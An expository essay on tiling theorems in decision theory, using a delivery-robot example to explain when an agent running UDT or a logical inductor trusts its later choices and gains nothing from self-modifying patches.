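Policy Coordination fails in the case of the red and green buttons. Pressing green twice is the best policy, but an agent that expects to press red on the other occasion prefers red now. A larger problem is that the agent trusts its later choices almost entirely because we have assumed that it thinks well of them, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They prove the same conclusion in Theorem 3 from assumptions about how the agent reasons.

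A small example makes these assumptions easier to follow. A delivery robot loads its cart in the morning and chooses a route in the afternoon. Careful loading is worth 3 and quick loading is worth 1. The north route is worth 5 and the south route is worth 2. The best combination is therefore careful loading and the north route, which is worth 8. In the morning the robot can also install a patch that fixes the afternoon's route. For the robot, the theorem's five assumptions come to this:

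- Limited Self-Modification: a patch fixes exactly one other response, and it can't force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: loading carefully and installing a patch for the north route is worth the same as loading carefully when the robot's own policy is to go north.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: "argmax" means the option with the highest score. Suppose the robot compared every combination of loading and route, and took the route from the best one. It must expect this route, described only in those words, to do at least as well as the best combination it can name.
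- Action Coordination: the robot is certain that the route that looks best by itself is also the route in the best combination that involves no patch.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the robot is certain that in the afternoon it will take whichever route UDT 1.0 ranks highest. It needn't know which route that is.

The proof goes step by step from the value of an arbitrary patch to the value of having no patch, and the value does not fall at any step. The table shows these steps for a patch for the south route.

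| What the robot evaluates | Why the value is at least as high as in the row above | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Careful loading with a patch for south | | 5 |
| Careful loading, with south as its own choice | Fine-Grained Fairness | 5 |
| The best loading, with south | It could still load carefully | 5 |
| The best loading, with the best route | It could still go south | 8 |
| The best loading, with whatever route a joint comparison would pick | Faith in Joint Argmax | 8 |
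| The best loading, with whatever route looks best by itself | Action Coordination | 8 |
| The best loading, with nothing said about the route | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | 8 |

The patch is worth 5 and doing without it is worth 8. If the patch were for the north route, every row would be 8 and the robot would be indifferent. The robot doesn't have to predict its own route in either case. It knows the rule it will use to choose, so it can conclude that interfering won't help.

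### Where the robot's trust breaks down

The row that uses Faith in Joint Argmax is the most demanding. In the rows above it, the robot evaluates routes by name. From this row on, it evaluates "whatever route comes out best", and it must give this description the full value of 8 without knowing that it refers to the north route. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that this requirement almost violates the principle that an agent shouldn't need to predict its successor.

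Suppose the robot values careful loading at 8 with the north route and at 5 with the south route, but is only 90 per cent sure that its own comparison in the afternoon will favour north. Leaving the choice until then is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. A patch that makes it take the north route is worth 8, so the robot would give up as much as 0.3 in value to have it. The other four assumptions still hold. The robot is sure that it will follow its afternoon estimates, but not what those estimates will be.

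Action Coordination can fail even if the robot has no doubts about its arithmetic. Suppose that quick loading buries the northern parcels, so it is worth 0 with the north route and 6 with the south route. Careful loading is still worth 8 with the north route and 5 with the south. Suppose also that the robot can't tell in the afternoon how it loaded the cart, that neither choice is evidence about the other, and that its prior probability of loading carefully is 20 per cent. Without a patch, it values the north route at 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and the south route at 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8. It will therefore go south, so in the morning it does better to load quickly and get 6. Loading carefully with a patch that makes it go north would get 8, so the patch is worth up to 2 to the robot. If its prior probability of loading carefully had been more than two-thirds, it would have gone north and got 8 without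 a patch.

An earlier version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, required even more coordination. It applied only if learning how the robot would load the cart could never change which route was best.

Limited Self-Modification is also a severe restriction. Replacing a decision rule or a goal would usually change many responses at once, so Theorem 3 doesn't cover Gandhi's pill or the causal decision theorist who wants to become a one-boxer. Demski and colleagues expect that later work can relax this restriction considerably. They are more concerned about how much the agent has to know about its own reasoning. The proof nests one expectation inside another, so the agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs. The known mathematical framework that allows this without contradiction can't be run on a computer.

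### Reasoners that haven't finished thinking

Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The usual defence of the theory's rules is that a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from anyone who broke them. But a bookmaker who has calculated a distant digit of π can also profit from anyone who hasn't, and it isn't irrational to have limited time to calculate.

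Logical induction requires only that an agent not be easy to exploit. Each day, a logical inductor sets prices for a finite list of arithmetical sentences, as though each sentence were a share that pays 1 if it is true. Over time the list grows, and a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that no "polynomial-time trader with bounded risk" can make unbounded profit from these prices, where "polynomial-time" means roughly that the trader's calculations don't become impossibly long. Suppose the inductor priced each of the ten possible values of some distant digit at 0.2. A trader could sell one share in each for a total of 2, and would later have to pay out only 1. If the inductor made the same mistake with digit after digit, the trader's profit would grow without limit, so the inductor must eventually stop, though it may make any finite number of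 mistakes first.

A restricted tiling result shows that an agent using a logical inductor expects, in the long run, to gain nothing by handing over any fixed number of its next choices to another program. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions by its current estimates of the utility each would lead to. The proof needs something like the robot's trust in its afternoon self. The agent's estimate for "whatever I do next" must approach its estimate for the particular action it will take, even if its last few actions had been different.

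The other program must be blind, meaning its choices can't depend on the environment or on the agent's estimates. The agent can then work out all its moves in advance, so we can infer little from the result about more capable rivals. Utility in this model also depends only on the actions the agent takes, so the model can't represent a predictor whose forecast varies with the agent's policy. An agent in Newcomb's problem would learn to take both boxes.

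The assumption about "whatever I do next" fails in some environments. Suppose an environment simulates the agent to predict which of two actions it will take, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent can't tell which action it will take, so it values each at ½, but it values acting at 0 because it knows it always loses. It would do better to let a coin flip choose its action, provided the environment kept simulating the old program.

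Trust is also harder to sustain over many steps. An agent trusts itself for two steps because it trusts itself for one and expects to trust itself again after that, so any doubts accumulate. A swimmer with a 1 per cent chance of giving up in any hour has a 90 per cent chance of reaching an island ten hours away, but only a 37 per cent chance of reaching one 100 hours away. It may be wiser to stay on the beach than to set out for the farther island, even though a swimmer who kept going would certainly arrive. An agent also has less reason to defer to a later self that will have discarded information it has now.

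An agent also gets no feedback about actions it never takes, so its estimates for them can stay wrong indefinitely. Exploring would correct the estimates, but *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that its tiling argument fails for an exploring agent, because such an agent doesn't always take the action it ranks highest. If the delivery robot, with its original values, picks a route at random on one afternoon in 20, it goes south on half of those afternoons. It therefore expects 0.975 × 8 + 0.025 × 5 = 7.925, and a patch that made it always go north would add 0.075.

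Combining logical induction with UDT also requires deciding what counts as an observation. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even without seeing anything new, so Demski and colleagues let a policy respond to the agent's entire state of belief. But a sentence that fully described tomorrow's beliefs would be far longer than any sentence to which the inductor has assigned a probability today. Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that the paper summarises, adds rules for assigning probabilities to these long sentences. Under these rules, today's probability for a claim must equal the average of its possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. For instance, a claim at 0.5 today might be equally likely to be at 0.8 or 0.2 tomorrow. UDT can then treat each day of thinking as an observation of which probabilities came up.

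These rules are still too weak. An inductor could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, even if it were wrong every day. Demski and colleagues conjecture that UDT 1.0 could work with two more requirements. The first is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. The second is that an agent that believes a general law should also believe its instances, including those too long to have a price yet.

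### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* continues this work. It appears without an author's name on the website of a mathematics PhD student who goes by Ed. Eduard Kapelko probably wrote it, because the site lists a "cyclic ablation paper" among Ed's projects and Kapelko wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), an experiment on removing deception from a small language model.

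The document first lets the robot's faith be off by some amount ε, and shows that no patch can then look more than ε better than having no patch. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the faith assumption only once, and every later step is an equality, so the error passes through unchanged. The robot that was 90 per cent sure of its comparison fell short of the assumption by 0.3, and 0.3 was the most it would give up for a patch. Errors in the coordination and knowledge steps add to the total rather than compounding. If utility runs from 0 to 1, and the robot gives a step a 1 per cent chance of failing under each of the two descriptions it equates, that step adds at most 0.02. Errors can still compound over a long line of imperfect optimisers.

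In the document, the agent faces the same problem repeatedly so that its errors shrink. It follows a model of limited reasoning that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023. The agent considers hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a promised reward, and checks them against the rewards it receives. Averaged over all rounds so far, both its loss from choosing badly and its preference for self-modification tend to zero. If the best choice beats all others by a clear margin, the agent makes it in nearly every round. For example, with a margin of 0.1 and an average loss of 0.001, it can have chosen wrongly in at most 1 per cent of rounds.

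An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. For example, an agent that makes a mistake on every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) would have made 1,000 mistakes after a million rounds. Its error rate would then be 0.1 per cent and still falling.

The result keeps both Fine-Grained Fairness and the restriction to patches that fix one response. It also needs a way to secure coordination, and the document offers three. The simplest is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in another, and that one of its options is best whatever it does elsewhere. Without the first assumption, the agent may not rate that option highest. Suppose careful loading is worth 0.9 with the north route and 0.2 with the south route, while quick loading is worth 0.8 and 0.1. Careful loading is better by 0.1 on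 either route. But if the robot takes careful loading as a sign that it will go south, and quick loading as a sign that it will go north, it values careful loading at 0.2 and quick loading at 0.8, so it loads quickly.

The agent can instead use its own estimates to check that its actual choice is at least as good as the alternatives whatever it does elsewhere. This replaces an assumption about the world with one the agent can verify. But the guarantee then covers only policies that pass the check, and the best policy may not pass.

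The remaining way is to commit to exploring. The agent tries every combination infinitely often, but in an ever smaller share of rounds, so the average reward lost to exploring also approaches zero. This works only if the agent faces the problem many times and the long-run average reward for each combination stays the same. The agent can learn what a patch is worth without installing it. By Fine-Grained Fairness, loading carefully with a patch for the north route is worth the same as loading carefully and then going north, which the agent can try on any day.

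This applies only to a narrow kind of successor. The proof depends on the robot evaluating its afternoon choice using its estimates from the same round. An afternoon robot that had spent the intervening hours thinking would have better estimates, and the more interesting question is whether the morning robot could trust those. A newly built agent with its own inductor would have a separate set of prices, and the document leaves that case open.

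### Changes that an agent can't learn about

The robot can easily learn about a patch for one afternoon, because it can see how the afternoon went and choose differently the next day. If a patch locks in the route for every future afternoon, then after a year the robot has seen 365 of its consequences, and an unlimited number are still to come. Demski and colleagues conclude that an agent can't learn the quality of a self-modification that changes it permanently, whether the change locks in infinitely many responses directly or sets off an endless chain of further changes. For this reason, they expect even the most realistic tiling theorems to retain some limit on self-modification.

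Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, everything after the first 1,000 days has less than 0.01 per cent of the total weight, so by then the robot would have seen nearly everything it cared about. But it would also have lived with the patch for almost three years, and the knowledge would come too late to use. It could learn from other robots that had installed the same patch, if there were any and they were similar enough.

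The robot also can't try out a permanent patch by imitating it, as it can with a patch for one afternoon, because the imitation would never end. An average error that approaches zero offers little reassurance when a single mistake is irreversible. If the agent that erred on rounds 1, 4, 9 and 16 had been able to make permanent changes, it could have made a bad one in the first round and never reached the later rounds in which its estimates improved.

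An agent may still know in advance that some changes will leave its successor able to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that can modify the models they use to find patterns in data. A learner that can fit any pattern may match its past data perfectly but fail to predict new cases. The usual guarantees that a learner will do well on new cases therefore depend on its capacity, a measure of how varied a set of patterns its models can fit. The paper proves that these guarantees survive self-modification if and only if the set of all models the agent could ever reach under its rule for changing itself has bounded capacity. A parent could check this by examining the rule, without predicting which models its successors will choose or what they will learn.
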